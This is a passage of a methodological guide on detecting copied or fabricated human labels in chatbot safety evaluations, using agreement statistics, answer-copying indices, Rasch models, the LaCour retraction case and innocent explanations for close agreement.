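Shvets suggests that unusually stable "human" labels could be a warning sign, since three language models repeated their own labels with kappas of 0.50 to 0.85. However, the models repeated the task almost immediately, while the human expert had months to forget the first labels. The expert was also interpreting myths, which is very different from labelling threats, and one person's results cannot tell us much about other people.

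Most investigators won't find records of the same person grading the same item twice. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) notes that existing benchmarks for AI-written text lack these repeated grades for human raters, although researchers in fields such as essay grading and physical therapy routinely report them. This is unfortunate because self-agreement is particularly informative when the grades are subjective. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) points out that we can expect people to be consistent in their own opinions even when we don't expect them to agree with each other.

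### Agreement on comparable tasks

If A and B have no repeated grades, the investigator can look at how closely other raters have agreed. Recent studies of safety grades and similarly subjective grades report agreement ranging from none to a kappa near 0.8.

Agreement tends to be higher when graders have detailed guidelines. *VERA-MH* (2026), which tests how safely chatbots handle conversations about mental health, narrowed its rubric's questions and arranged them in a fixed flow. In *Exploring Safety Alignment Evaluation of LLMs in Chinese Mental Health Dialogues* (2025), annotators followed grading rules that experts had written, and the researchers compared the annotators' grades with the experts' on a shared subset.

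A good rubric doesn't guarantee close agreement, though. The three psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues had detailed descriptions of every score and practised together for 90 minutes, but they still agreed poorly on all eight qualities they graded. Changing raters can also lower agreement. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), agreement on whether a text contained stigma dropped sharply when a new annotator joined. The new annotator found stigma in 67% of items, compared with 30% and 25% for the two existing annotators.

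Outside AI safety, Mao (2026), in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, had two people judge, without seeing each other's labels, whether later astronomy papers had answered a set of research questions. They agreed only slightly more than chance would predict. The most advanced language models agreed with one another far more closely on the same items, with a kappa of 0.60.

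| Study | Raters and items | Agreement between human raters |
|---|---|---|
| *VERA-MH* | Clinicians, simulated mental health conversations | 0.77, chance-corrected |
| *Exploring Safety Alignment Evaluation of LLMs in Chinese Mental Health Dialogues* | Experts and annotators, a subset of 800 question-and-answer pairs | Cohen's kappa 0.70 |
| *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* | Three experienced annotators, then two of them with a newcomer | AC1 0.62, then 0.22 |
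| Dsouza and Kovatchev | 33 students, 1,440 chatbot responses, two raters for each | Weighted kappa 0.48 |
| Jafari and colleagues | Three psychiatrists, 360 chatbot responses | ICC 0.09 to 0.30 for a single rater |
| Mao | Two annotators, 90 items | Cohen's kappa 0.17 |

A and B's kappa of 0.85 is higher than anything in the table, but not alarming on its own. Its confidence interval includes 0.77, choosing between two labels is simpler than most of the tasks in the table, and the different statistics are not strictly comparable. The best comparison would be another pair of raters who used the same rubric on similar responses, with a similar share of harmful ones. Published figures may also be higher than is typical, because researchers can leave out poor agreement. If so, unusually close agreement stands out a little more than the table suggests.

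Severity scores can be more revealing than labels because graders have more ways to differ. Dsouza and Kovatchev's students gave a response the same score out of five 36% of the time, and were within one point of each other 72% of the time. The students' instructions were deliberately vague, so A and B should agree more often with a proper rubric. But identical severity scores from A and B on 190 of the 200 responses would be much stranger than 190 matching two-way labels.

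### The accuracy that agreement implies

The investigator can also work out how accurate A and B would need to be to reach a given level of agreement. Suppose each rater gives the correct one of two labels with probability a, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right, which has probability a², or when both are wrong, which has probability (1 − a)². Expected agreement is therefore a² + (1 − a)².

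| Accuracy of each rater | Expected agreement |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.68 |
| 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 0.95 | 0.905 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 |

Under these assumptions, A and B would each need to be about 97% accurate to agree on 95% of the items, and about 99% accurate to agree on 98%. If careful expert regrading showed that each was right only 90% of the time, their 95% agreement would be well above the 82% the formula predicts.

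Agreement can exceed the prediction, however, because some responses are harder to grade than others. Suppose both raters are always right on 160 easy responses and each toss a coin on the other 40. Their average accuracy is still 90%, but they agree on all the easy responses and half of the hard ones, so their agreement is 90% rather than the predicted 82%. Responses that lead both raters to make the same error raise agreement further.

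The formula is also of little use when harmful responses are very rare. If only 1 response in 100 is harmful, a rater can be 99% accurate by labelling everything "not harmful", and two such raters will agree every time.

### Items with more than one defensible grade

Calculating accuracy assumes that each item has one correct label, which is not always true. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) proposes the term "human label variation" for differences in labels that arise from genuine disagreement, from subjectivity, or because two or more views are plausible. Item 57 in the invented set, the "firm" message to a former partner, is an example.

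The psychiatrists' grades show how much defensible standards can differ. One of the eight qualities they graded was how clearly the chatbot stated its limits. In interviews afterwards, one psychiatrist said a response earned a high score only if it reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. The more lenient psychiatrist gave 170 responses a 4, and the stricter one gave 163 of those a 2.

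The stricter psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a score of 2 and had a coherent reason, given in the interview, though someone who saw only the scores might suspect that the psychiatrist hadn't read the responses. The psychiatrists also disagreed more about responses involving suicide and hallucinations than about those involving ADHD, so low agreement on the most serious items doesn't necessarily mean that anyone was careless.

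Evaluators could record some of this ambiguity by letting raters select every label they consider reasonable, which Guerdan and colleagues call response set elicitation. B could then mark item 57 as both "harmful" and "not harmful". If the form accepts only one label, the investigator has to identify the contested items another way. Grades from a different study may not help. Dsouza and Kovatchev found little overlap between the responses that divided the students in one of their two formats and those that divided them in the other.

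Even a small number of contested items limits how often independent raters are likely to agree. Suppose 20 of the 200 invented responses resemble item 57, and each rater is equally likely to choose either label for them. If A and B make no mistakes on the other 180, they should agree on about 190 responses, or 95%. To reach 98%, they would have to match on at least 16 of the 20 contested items, which would happen by chance about 0.6% of the time. Two raters who both lean towards caution would match more often, so the investigator should check how A and B have graded similar items before relying on the 0.6% figure.

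## Testing whether raters agree too closely to be independent

An overall agreement figure gives every match the same weight, but shared errors are much better evidence of copying than shared correct labels. If a chatbot explains how to poison someone and two raters both label the response harmful, they probably agree because it is harmful. If both label it not harmful, accuracy can't explain the match, so copying becomes a more serious possibility.

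Suppose a careful expert regrades the 200 responses in the invented study. Judged by the expert's labels, A is wrong on 20 items and B on 18, so B is right 91% of the time. If B copied A's label for an item, the two would match whether or not A was right. If B graded independently and all items were equally hard, B would match A on 91% of the items A got right but only 9% of the items A got wrong. A match therefore multiplies the odds that B copied by 1/0.91, or about 1.1, when A's label is right, and by 1/0.09, or about 11, when it is wrong.

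Shared errors can be even more revealing in the severity scores, because a five-point score can be wrong in four ways. Honest errors tend to fall next to the correct score, so if the expert gives a response a 2, a shared 3 from A and B isn't very surprising, but a shared 5 would be much stranger.

### The shared-error test

In the invented study, A and B made 14 of their errors on the same items:

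| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 176 | 4 | 180 |
| A wrong | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Total | 182 | 18 | 200 |

If the two raters' errors were unrelated, B should have been wrong on about 9% of the 20 items A got wrong, or 1.8 items. Expected agreement would be 0.90 × 0.91 + 0.10 × 0.09, or about 0.83, compared with the actual 0.95. With only two labels and fixed error totals, each extra shared error removes two disagreements, so the number of shared errors and the agreement rate can be calculated from each other and count as one piece of evidence.

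To find out how surprising 14 shared errors are, imagine 200 cards, 20 of which carry a mark for A's errors. B's errors are 18 cards drawn at random. The hypergeometric distribution gives the chance of drawing exactly k marked cards:

P(k) = C(20, k) × C(180, 18 − k) / C(200, 18)

Here C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r items from n. Adding P(k) for k from 14 to 18 gives the chance of at least 14 shared errors.

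| Shared errors | Agreement | Chance of at least this many |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 84% | 26% |
| 5 | 86% | 2.2% |
| 7 | 88% | 1 in 1,800 |
| 10 | 91% | 1 in 4 million |
| 14 | 95% | 9 in 100 trillion |

The last figure is not the probability that A and B are innocent. It is the chance of so much overlap if the raters worked independently and several other assumptions also hold:

- The reference labels are correct. If the expert misread 14 responses that A and B both understood, the test would count 14 shared errors that were really the expert's.
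- The reference labels don't come from A and B. If the researchers adjudicated only the disagreements and treated every agreed label as correct, there would be no shared errors to find, however much B copied.
- Every item is equally likely to mislead a rater. A few hard items can produce a large overlap without any copying. So can tiredness, if both raters graded the responses in the same order and made most of their errors near the end.
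- Raters are as likely to err on harmful responses as on harmless ones. Many raters miss harm more often than they see it where there is none.
- The investigator had a reason to test A and B before seeing the results. Someone who tests hundreds of pairs will find a few unusual ones by chance and needs to correct for that.

The fourth assumption is easy to relax. Suppose the expert labels 50 of the 200 responses harmful. Given how often A and B used each label, each must have missed 13 harmful responses, while A wrongly labelled 7 harmless ones harmful and B wrongly labelled 5. Applying the same reasoning separately to the harmful and harmless responses, we should expect 13 × 13 / 50 + 7 × 5 / 150, or about 3.6 shared errors. The chance of 14 or more is now about 1 in 6 billion, nearly 2,000 times higher than before. That chance is still tiny, but the increase shows how much the result depends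 on the assumptions. The least realistic one is that all items are equally difficult, and allowing for harder items requires more data.

### Answer-copying indices

Examiners have studied much the same problem for decades. When two students give suspiciously similar answers to a multiple-choice exam, examiners calculate an answer-copying index, which compares the number of matching answers with the number expected without copying. Evaluators can apply the same indices to grading by treating raters as students and the items they grade as exam questions.

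The K-index counts only matching wrong answers. Educational Testing Service, a large American testing organization, uses it to assess unusual agreement of this kind (Lewis and Thayer, 1998, *The Power of the K-Index (or PMIR) to Detect Copying*). The examiner takes the questions that the suspected source got wrong and estimates how often the suspected copier would give the same wrong answers by chance. The estimate comes from other students who made as many errors as the suspected copier.

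For the invented study, the investigator would need other raters who graded the same 200 responses about as accurately as B. If those raters repeated 30% of A's errors on average, we would expect B to repeat about 6 of the 20. Under a binomial distribution, the chance that B would repeat 14 or more is about 1 in 3,800. This is much less extreme than 9 in 100 trillion because it accounts for the fact that many of the items A got wrong were hard, as the other raters' errors show.

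The K-index tends to be conservative. In the simulations in Sotaridona and Meijer's *Statistical properties of the K-index for detecting answer copying*, every version tested flagged innocent pairs less often than its nominal error rate. But the K-index counts matching errors, so it can't detect copying from a source who made none. A lazy rater could therefore copy from a very accurate colleague without being flagged.

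Wollack's omega counts all matching answers, right or wrong. For each question, a statistical model estimates how likely the suspected copier was to choose the source's answer, given the copier's ability and how attractive each option is to students of that ability. Adding up these probabilities gives the expected number of matches, and omega is:

omega = (observed matches − expected matches) / standard deviation of the matches

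In the invented study, the simplest version of omega assumes B has a 91% chance of matching A on the 180 items A got right and a 9% chance on the other 20. The expected number of matches is therefore 165.6, with a standard deviation of about 4.0. A and B actually matched on 190 items, so omega is about 6. A proper calculation would use a different probability for each item.

The generalized binomial test also counts all matches, but it uses their exact distribution instead of approximating it with a bell curve. Its symmetric form treats both people's answers as uncertain. If A and B had the same 82.8% chance of matching on every item, the chance of 190 or more matches would be about 1 in 5.6 million. Omega gives a more extreme result partly because it treats A's labels as fixed, which narrows the range of plausible totals.

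*A derivation of the optimal answer-copying index and some applications* (Romero, Riascos and Jara, 2014) suggests choosing between these forms based on what is suspected. Treating A's answers as fixed makes sense if B may have copied from A without A's help, while a symmetric test is better if they may have worked together. In simulations based on 12 national school exams in Colombia, a version of omega with the source's answers fixed detected the most copying among the indices that kept false alarms under control.

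Romero and colleagues also proved that if the match probabilities are known, the most powerful test based on the number of matches flags pairs with too many. In practice, investigators have to estimate these probabilities, and a bad estimate can make an innocent pair look guilty. National exams provide answers from thousands of students, whereas a safety evaluation may have two raters, too few to estimate how hard each item is. For evaluations with more raters, Zopluoglu's *CopyDetect* offers free software for all three indices, and RDocumentation's *CopyDetect1* describes a version for answers that are either right or wrong, which would suit the harmfulness labels.

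Even with good data, Romero and colleagues treat a high index as a flag, not proof, because two students with similar schooling may answer alike. Raters who trained together on one rubric may also score alike. In Colombia, when an examination room has many flags, everyone in it retakes the exam under stricter supervision.

### Estimating accuracy without reference labels

The shared-error test and the K-index require knowing which labels are wrong, but expert regrading is expensive. In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate raters' accuracy without it. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) says they wanted to recover patients' true answers from inconsistent records, and calls their model a "workhorse" for combining labels from many people.

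The model gives each rater a confusion matrix, a table of how often the rater uses each label for items of each true type. In the invented study, B's matrix would show that B labelled 37 of the 50 truly harmful responses harmful (74%), along with 5 of the 150 harmless ones (3%). The true labels are unknown at first, so the method works in a loop, which *DAiSEE* (2016), a project on recognizing viewers' engagement from video, describes:

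1. Estimate the correct label for each item from all the raters' labels, for example by majority vote.
2. Calculate each rater's error rates against those estimates.
3. Estimate the correct labels again, taking the error rates into account.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the results settle.

Testing whether raters are independent requires at least three of them. With two raters and two labels, the data provide only three independent figures, but the model has five unknowns: the share of harmful items and two error rates for each rater.

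The model assumes that raters' errors are independent once the true label is known, as *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) sets out. If a response is truly harmful, learning that rater A missed it should not change our estimate of the chance that rater B missed it too. The model allows a rater's accuracy to differ between harmful and harmless responses, but *Snorkel* (2017) points out that it does not allow accuracy to depend on the particular item, so it cannot represent hard items.

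Copying is a particularly damaging violation of the independence assumption because it can make the most accurate rater look the least accurate and hide the copied errors. Suppose, in a simpler version of the invented study, that B copied all of A's labels, including 20 errors. A third rater, C, graded independently and made only 10 errors, one of them on an item that A also got wrong. A and B outvote C on all 28 items where C disagrees with them. The model therefore estimates that A and B made no errors and that C made 28, and it treats all 20 of A's errors as correct labels.

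An investigator who suspects A and B can reduce this problem by leaving both out. If at least three other raters graded the items, the model can estimate the correct labels from their grades alone. The investigator can then use these estimates in the shared-error test, although they will probably be less accurate than an expert's labels and will still contain any mistakes that all the raters tend to make.

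### Allowing for difficult items and strict raters

The many-facet Rasch model, which language examiners use to adjust for strict and lenient markers, allows for differences between items as well as between raters. For two labels, a simple version is:

log(p / (1 − p)) = how harmful the response seems − the rater's threshold

Here p is the probability that the rater labels the response harmful. Suppose a response scores 2 for harmfulness, A's threshold is 0.5 and B's is −0.5. The formula gives A an 82% chance of labelling it harmful and B a 92% chance. If they grade independently, the probability that they agree should be 0.82 × 0.92 + 0.18 × 0.08, or about 77%.

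The same method works for scores. *Table 7 Agreement Statistics*, a help page for Winsteps, software that fits the model, gives an example with two raters. One gives scores of 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of 10%, 40% and 50%, and the other with probabilities of 20%, 60% and 20%. Multiplying the two probabilities for each score and adding the results gives an expected agreement of 2% + 24% + 10%, or 36%.

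Doing this for every item and adding up the results gives the expected number of matches if the raters are independent. The model doesn't require knowing which labels are correct. If a misleading response fools nearly everyone, its estimated harmfulness is low, and the model predicts that A and B will agree it is harmless.

Suppose ten raters graded the 200 invented responses, and the investigator uses the eight raters other than A and B to estimate how harmful each response seems. On 150 clear responses, A and B should each give the usual label 97% of the time, so they should agree about 94% of the time. On the 50 contested responses, they should agree about half the time. The expected total is about 166 matches, or 83%, with a standard deviation of 4.6. A and B actually matched on 190, about five standard deviations more, so much of the excess agreement remains after allowing for hard items.

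Winsteps' *Inter-rater and intra-rater Reliability* suggests a version of kappa that replaces chance agreement with the model's expected agreement. This kappa should be close to 0 for independent raters. For A and B, whose observed agreement is 95% and expected agreement is 83%, it is (95 − 83) / (100 − 83), or about 0.7.

Real raters usually agree a little more than the model predicts. Winsteps reports two sets of ratings in which observed agreement was 29.5% against a predicted 21.6%, and 18.8% against a predicted 13.9%. The adjusted kappas are about 0.10 and 0.06. Winsteps attributes the second excess to a subconscious pressure to meet other people's expectations, but offers no direct evidence. It treats a small excess as normal for trained raters, but takes a large one to mean that they did not rate independently.

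In one Winsteps example, three senior scientists rate seven junior colleagues on five traits. Two of them gave the same score 51.4% of the time, about twice the expected 25.9%, which gives an adjusted kappa of about 0.34. Winsteps concludes only that the two seem to "share something" that the third does not. The scores can't show more than that, because the two could have agreed this often either by discussing the junior scientists or by having similar views of them.

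The model also produces fit statistics, which show whether each rater's scores vary around the model's predictions as much as they should. The expected value is 1, and lower values mean the rater is unusually predictable. In the Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), Thomas Eckes suggests that low values can be a sign of collusion where raters work in pairs. Two insecure raters might consult each other, or one might imitate the other to avoid a penalty for disagreeing. But a rater who gives nearly everything a middling score can also get a low value. In Eckes's own data, the two strictest of the 18 raters agreed closely simply because both marked essays very harshly.

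Researchers have begun to apply the model to human grades of AI outputs. In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) fitted it to 15 people's ratings of news summaries, most of them written by AI models. The raters differed noticeably in strictness, and adjusting for this changed which AI models ranked highest. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish stress that raters need to grade enough of the same summaries, or the model can't tell whether low scores come from a strict rater or from poor summaries.

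With only A and B, the method would be circular because the model would have to estimate each response's harmfulness from the same labels being tested. If B had copied all of A's labels, nearly every response would look clear-cut, and near-perfect agreement would seem normal. Even with more raters, ordinary versions of the model assume that the ratings of an item are independent once its harmfulness and the raters' thresholds are known. Wilson and Hoskens (2001), in *The Rater Bundle Model*, observe that repeated ratings of the same work violate this assumption, which makes the results look more reliable than they are. They add terms to the model that directly measure the remaining dependence between ratings.

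### Comparing every pair of raters

Because honest raters often exceed the predicted agreement, the best comparison for A and B is other pairs who graded the same items. Ten raters form 45 pairs. A permutation test, which repeatedly shuffles the real data to see what chance alone would produce, can give every pair a comparable score:

1. Group the items by how many of the other eight raters labelled them harmful.
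2. Count how many of A's and B's labels match.
3. Shuffle B's labels within each group and count the matches again.
4. Repeat the shuffle 10,000 times and calculate how many standard deviations the real count is above the average shuffled count.
5. Do the same for the other 44 pairs.

Shuffling B's labels within groups preserves how often B labels each kind of item harmful and breaks only the link between A's and B's labels on particular items. Suppose the other eight raters split evenly on 24 of the invented responses. A and B each labelled 12 of these harmful, including 11 of the same ones, so their labels matched on 22. Shuffling B's labels would produce about 12 matches on average, and 22 or more only about once in 19,000 shuffles. Two people who independently found these items hard to judge should not have labelled them so similarly.

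The investigator should then compare A and B's score with those of the other pairs. If most pairs score between 0 and 2 and A and B score 6, the usual tendency of raters to agree does not explain the gap. If several pairs score 5 or more, the rubric or the training is a more likely cause than copying. Having the highest score is weak evidence by itself, because one of the 45 pairs must rank first. An investigator who chose A and B only after seeing all the scores should also correct for the number of pairs.

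This test requires several raters, most of whom graded honestly, but no reference labels or formula for how people grade. If five of the ten raters had copied from the same sheet, their labels would also determine which items seemed contested. The result is symmetric, so it can't show whether B copied from A or A from B. The edit history is usually a better guide to that.

### The LaCour case

One person's repeated answers can also agree too closely. This was among the first things that made political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla wonder about a December 2014 study in *Science* by Michael LaCour and Donald Green. The study reported that a 20-minute conversation with a gay canvasser made voters warmer towards gay people for more than a year. Its data supposedly came from 11,948 voters in Los Angeles County, who answered the same questions several times.

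Broockman, Kalla and Aronow (2015), in *Irregularities in LaCour (2014)*, examined answers to a "feeling thermometer", a question that asks people to rate their feelings towards a group from 0 to 100. Such answers, like repeated grades, normally vary from one occasion to the next. In the first of LaCour (2014)'s two experiments, the correlation between first and second answers was 0.998 among voters in the control group, whom no canvasser had visited.

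This might have had an innocent explanation. An early version of the paper said the second survey had started each voter's thermometer at their previous answer, so voters who left it alone would have repeated that answer exactly. Broockman and colleagues therefore concentrated on the second experiment, where the first answers still correlated at 0.96 to 0.97 with those in each of the three later rounds. This made the thermometer more reliable than almost any other survey question they knew of.

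It is also suspicious that the later answers correlated less with each other (0.93 to 0.94) than with the first round. If someone had created each later round by adding fresh random noise to the first, the correlation between two later rounds should be roughly the product of their correlations with the first. For the second and third rounds, that product is 0.972 × 0.959, or 0.932, and the actual correlation was 0.931. If real voters had changed their minds between the first and second rounds, some of that change should have carried over into the third.

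Broockman and colleagues then suspected that the first-round answers came from the Cooperative Campaign Analysis Project, a 2012 national survey that included the same question and was available to LaCour. They replaced missing answers in the survey with 50, where such scales often start by default, and compared the two sets using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The test finds the largest gap between two distributions in the share of people at or below any given score. The gap was only 0.9 percentage points, small enough to be due to chance. Other surveys with a similar question differed from LaCour's data by 17 to 28 points, and even the national survey's Californian respondents differed by 6.

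Adding noise to real answers would also explain why round numbers became less common. In the control group of the second experiment, 231 of 1,203 people answered exactly 50 in the first round, but only 34 of 1,039 did in the second. The number answering exactly 0 rose from 1 to 38, as it would if someone had changed every negative result to 0. Broockman and colleagues added normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 8.4 to the national survey's answers, rounded the results and cut them off at 0 and 100. They couldn't statistically distinguish the resulting distribution from LaCour's third round. Someone who invented B's severity scores by adding small random changes to A's might leave similar traces.

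Broockman and colleagues wrote that no single irregularity was definitive. They also contacted the survey firm they believed had done the work, after their own pilot study got a much lower response rate than LaCour had reported. The firm said it did not know of the project and had never employed the person they asked for. Green requested a retraction on 19 May 2015, the day Broockman and colleagues published their report.

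LaCour posted a rebuttal on 29 May and admitted lying about some aspects of the data collection. Discover's *The Problem with Michael LaCour's Rebuttal* disputes the rebuttal. According to iMediaEthics, LaCour refused to give Green the respondents' contact details, saying institutional policy forbade it.

*Science* had retracted the paper the day before the rebuttal. McNutt (2015), in *Editorial retraction*, gave two reasons, both of which LaCour's lawyer had confirmed. The paper falsely claimed that respondents received cash payments, and it misstated who funded the work. McNutt mentioned the statistical irregularities separately, and added that LaCour had not produced the original survey data and did not agree to the retraction.

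## Innocent causes of very close agreement

In the invented study, A and B agreed on 190 of 200 responses and shared 14 errors. Copying could explain this, but so could shared training, a bad rule in the rubric or a form with the labels already filled in. An innocent cause has to explain this much agreement, since almost any two raters have some training or a few hard items in common. Most innocent causes affect everyone who had the same training, rubric or form, while copying usually affects one pair.

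### Training on the same examples

Raters often prepare by grading worked examples together and discussing the answers. They learn what to count as "harmful" and afterwards tend to grade borderline cases the same way, whether or not those grades are correct.

Clinical researchers routinely train raters together. Opler, Yavorsky and Daniel (2017) describe the traditional training for the Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale, on which clinicians rate symptoms of schizophrenia from 1 to 7. Clinicians watched recorded interviews at a meeting, scored them and discussed any scores that were far from the rest. In a newer format, small groups, often from the same clinic, discuss cases until they reach a consensus. Two colleagues trained this way may well agree more closely with each other than with people trained elsewhere.

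It is unclear how much training raises agreement. Opler and colleagues say well-controlled comparisons are rare because drug trial sponsors don't want to vary their methods within a trial. *Disentangling Anhedonia and Self-Stigma in Schizophrenia Using Bayesian Network Analysis* reports intraclass correlations of 0.80 to 0.92 among three psychiatrists who had practised together, but these come from only three interviews, with no untrained group for comparison.

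The evidence from exam marking on whether training helps is mixed. *Standardisation methods, mark schemes, and their impact on marking reliability* (2014), a review commissioned by England's exam regulator, Ofqual, describes a New Zealand university where markers still differed significantly in strictness after online training. Knoch followed markers of an English test for health professionals over eight sittings and found that training improved their strictness, bias and consistency no more than chance would. Xi and Mollaun had more success with a speaking test when their training recordings featured speakers of Indian languages more prominently, so the choice of examples may matter more than the training itself.

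Joint training is therefore a fairly weak explanation for agreement as close as A and B's, especially since the three psychiatrists who graded chatbot responses for Jafari and colleagues practised together and still agreed poorly. If training is the cause, everyone who attended the session should agree closely, particularly on responses that resemble the training examples. The investigator should also check whether any of those examples were among the 200 graded responses. If A and B learned the answers to 30 of them in training, their agreement on those 30 is not evidence of fabrication.

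### Rubrics that leave little choice

A detailed rubric can raise agreement much more than training seems to. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021), Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20. Everyone labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful, but each group had different instructions.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
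|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition didn't raise agreement. With the detailed guidelines, the average pair agreed almost as often as A and B did, on the same number of items and with the same number of labels. If A and B's rubric was equally detailed, their 95% agreement would be unremarkable.

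Exam marking shows a smaller effect in the same direction. Bramley (2009), in *Mark scheme features associated with different levels of marker agreement*, compared about 114,000 pairs of marks from 38 school exams. On one-mark questions, examiners and their team leaders agreed 99.4% of the time when the mark scheme gave a single accepted answer, and 96.7% of the time when the examiner had to recognize valid points however students expressed them. For questions worth five to nine marks, the gap grew to about 10 percentage points. Team leaders could see the first mark, which *A review of literature on item level marker agreement* notes may have boosted agreement. Examiners agreed slightly less on single-answer questions when the mark scheme also listed specific wrong answers.

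Bramley warns that a stricter mark scheme can raise agreement while making the marks less valid. An examiner who accepts only one of several correct answers will be very consistent but often wrong. Similarly, raters could easily apply a rule that counts a response as harmful only if it contains exact quantities, but they would miss a lot of dangerous advice.

A flawed rule like this can also explain shared errors. Suppose raters following the invented rubric must label a response "not harmful" whenever the user says the request is for a novel. In 12 such cases, the chatbot gives instructions that would work just as well outside a novel, and A and B both mislabel all 12. On the other 188 responses, A makes 8 errors and B makes 6, including 2 that they share. Two or more shared errors would occur by chance about 2% of the time, compared with 9 in 100 trillion for the original 14.

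Before accepting this explanation, the investigator should look at every response the rule covers. If A and B correctly labelled a dozen other harmful responses to supposed novelists, they were probably not following the rule. It would help if raters had noted which rule they used for each item, but *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) observes that annotators usually don't record this. Even if they do, they may choose a label first and then look for a rule to justify it.

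### Raters selected for agreeing

Some researchers test applicants and hire only those who give the expected answers. For *Embrace Divergence for Richer Insights* (2023), a study of AI-written news summaries, the researchers labelled some examples themselves and rejected applicants whose labels differed too much from theirs. Sixteen people passed all three rounds and did all the human grading. For a similar task, *Needle in a Haystack* (2022) describes a test that allowed applicants at most one mistake on each quality they graded.

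Graders who passed a screening test will tend to agree with each other, even where the test's writers were wrong, because the test selects people who agree with its writers. If the same writers later supply the reference labels, comparing the grades with those labels won't reveal the shared errors. The investigator should therefore ask for the test, its answers and the number of people who failed, and have a few competent people who never took it grade some of the same responses.

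A qualifying test may not explain very close agreement, however. *A rasch model to test the cross-cultural validity* describes clinicians who had to reach an intraclass correlation of 0.80 with expert scores. If two raters each correlate at 0.80 with the experts, and their departures from the experts' scores are unrelated, they would correlate at only about 0.64 with each other. If A and B agree much more closely than that after passing such a test, they must have something else in common.

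### Easy items and hard items

Two raters will agree on nearly everything if the items are obvious or nearly all deserve the same grade. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish looked at 371 summaries that at least two people had scored from 1 to 7. The scores for factual accuracy matched exactly 68.5% of the time, largely because most raters gave many 7s, but weighted kappa was only 0.50.

The investigator can check for this by leaving out the obvious items. In the invented study, 48 responses got a harmful label from at least one of the two raters, and 38 of those (79%) got one from both. This is lower than 95%, but still high. Easy items can't explain the shared errors, because raters rarely get easy items wrong.

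Hard items can lead two graders to make the same errors. *Features of a levels-based mark scheme and their effect on marking reliability* (Pinot de Moira, 2013) found that most of the variation in how reliably examiners marked extended answers came from peculiarities of individual answers. If certain chatbot responses are similarly difficult, graders A and B will both make their errors on those responses, and some of the errors will coincide.

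The shared-error test assumed that all 200 responses were equally likely to mislead a rater. Suppose instead that 40 are hard and that neither rater makes any errors on the other 160. B's 18 errors must then fall among those 40 responses, 20 of which A also got wrong, so the expected number of shared errors is 20 × 18 / 40, or 9. The observed 14 shared errors would still be unusual. If only 26 responses are hard, the expected number is 20 × 18 / 26, or about 13.8, so 14 is no longer unusual.

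| Responses on which errors can fall | Expected shared errors | Chance of 14 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.8 | 9 in 100 trillion |
| 40 | 9.0 | 1 in 550 |
| 35 | 10.3 | 1.3% |
| 30 | 12.0 | 12% |
| 26 | 13.8 | 62% |

The conclusion therefore depends heavily on how many responses are hard, and the investigator can't determine that number from A's and B's errors. Between them, A and B got 24 different responses wrong. If the investigator treated those 24 as the hard ones, the expected number of shared errors would be 15 and the excess would disappear, even if B had copied. Better guides are other raters' errors and experts' ratings of each response's difficulty, made without seeing A's and B's labels.

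The hard responses may also differ in difficulty. If half of the 40 mislead raters about three-quarters of the time and the other half about a fifth of the time, we should expect roughly 12 shared errors instead of 9.

If only 26 responses were hard, A got 77% of them wrong and B got 69% wrong. Both rates are worse than guessing, whereas with 40 hard responses A would be wrong on half, the same as guessing. With only two labels, ambiguity alone would not push error rates above 50%, so something about those 26 responses or the rubric must be pushing raters towards the wrong label. It should affect other raters the same way. If most of the other raters labelled those responses correctly, hard items do not explain the errors A and B share.

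### Grades shown in advance

Raters are more likely to agree with a grade they have already seen. Vidal Rodeiro tested this with exam scripts in *Agreement between outcomes from different double marking models* (2007). Two senior examiners each re-marked 100 Classical Greek scripts with the original marks and comments removed, and another 100 with them still visible. The paper was worth 60 marks, and the examiners gave exactly the original mark to 17% of the clean scripts and 50% of the annotated ones. Kappa was 0.81 for the clean scripts and 0.93 for the annotated ones.

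Murphy (1979) found a considerable difference in a similar experiment, reported in *Removing the marks from examination scripts before remarking them*. *An investigation of targeted double marking for GCSE and GCE*, from QCA, a former English exams authority, also warns that annotations may draw the second examiner's marks towards the first's.

A second examiner who can see the first mark may agree with it for reasons other than laziness. Vidal Rodeiro suggests that some examiners may see why the first examiner gave that mark and agree with it, even though they would not have noticed the same points themselves. The second mark may then be sound, but it is not an independent check on the first.

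Labels suggested by an LLM have a similar effect. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had crowdworkers choose themes for 200 quotes from community discussions about health and vaccines, with five people labelling each quote. When the crowdworkers could see an LLM's choices, the themes that most of the five chose overlapped more with those choices. They didn't fail significantly more comprehension questions when they had suggestions, so they probably hadn't stopped reading. Schroeder and colleagues also cite earlier research in which AI-suggested labels increased agreement between annotators. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), expert annotators' agreement with a language model also rose, from 43.9% to 71.5%, when they could see its suggestions.

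If A and B both used a pre-filled form, most of their shared errors should be errors in the form's suggestions, and other raters who used the form should have made them too. The investigator can ask for the stored suggestions and a copy of the form as raters first saw it. If the suggestions were wrong on all 14 items where A and B made the same error, there is no need to suppose that B saw A's labels. If the suggestions were right on most of the 14, the form doesn't explain why A and B both rejected them.

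### Discussing grades before recording them

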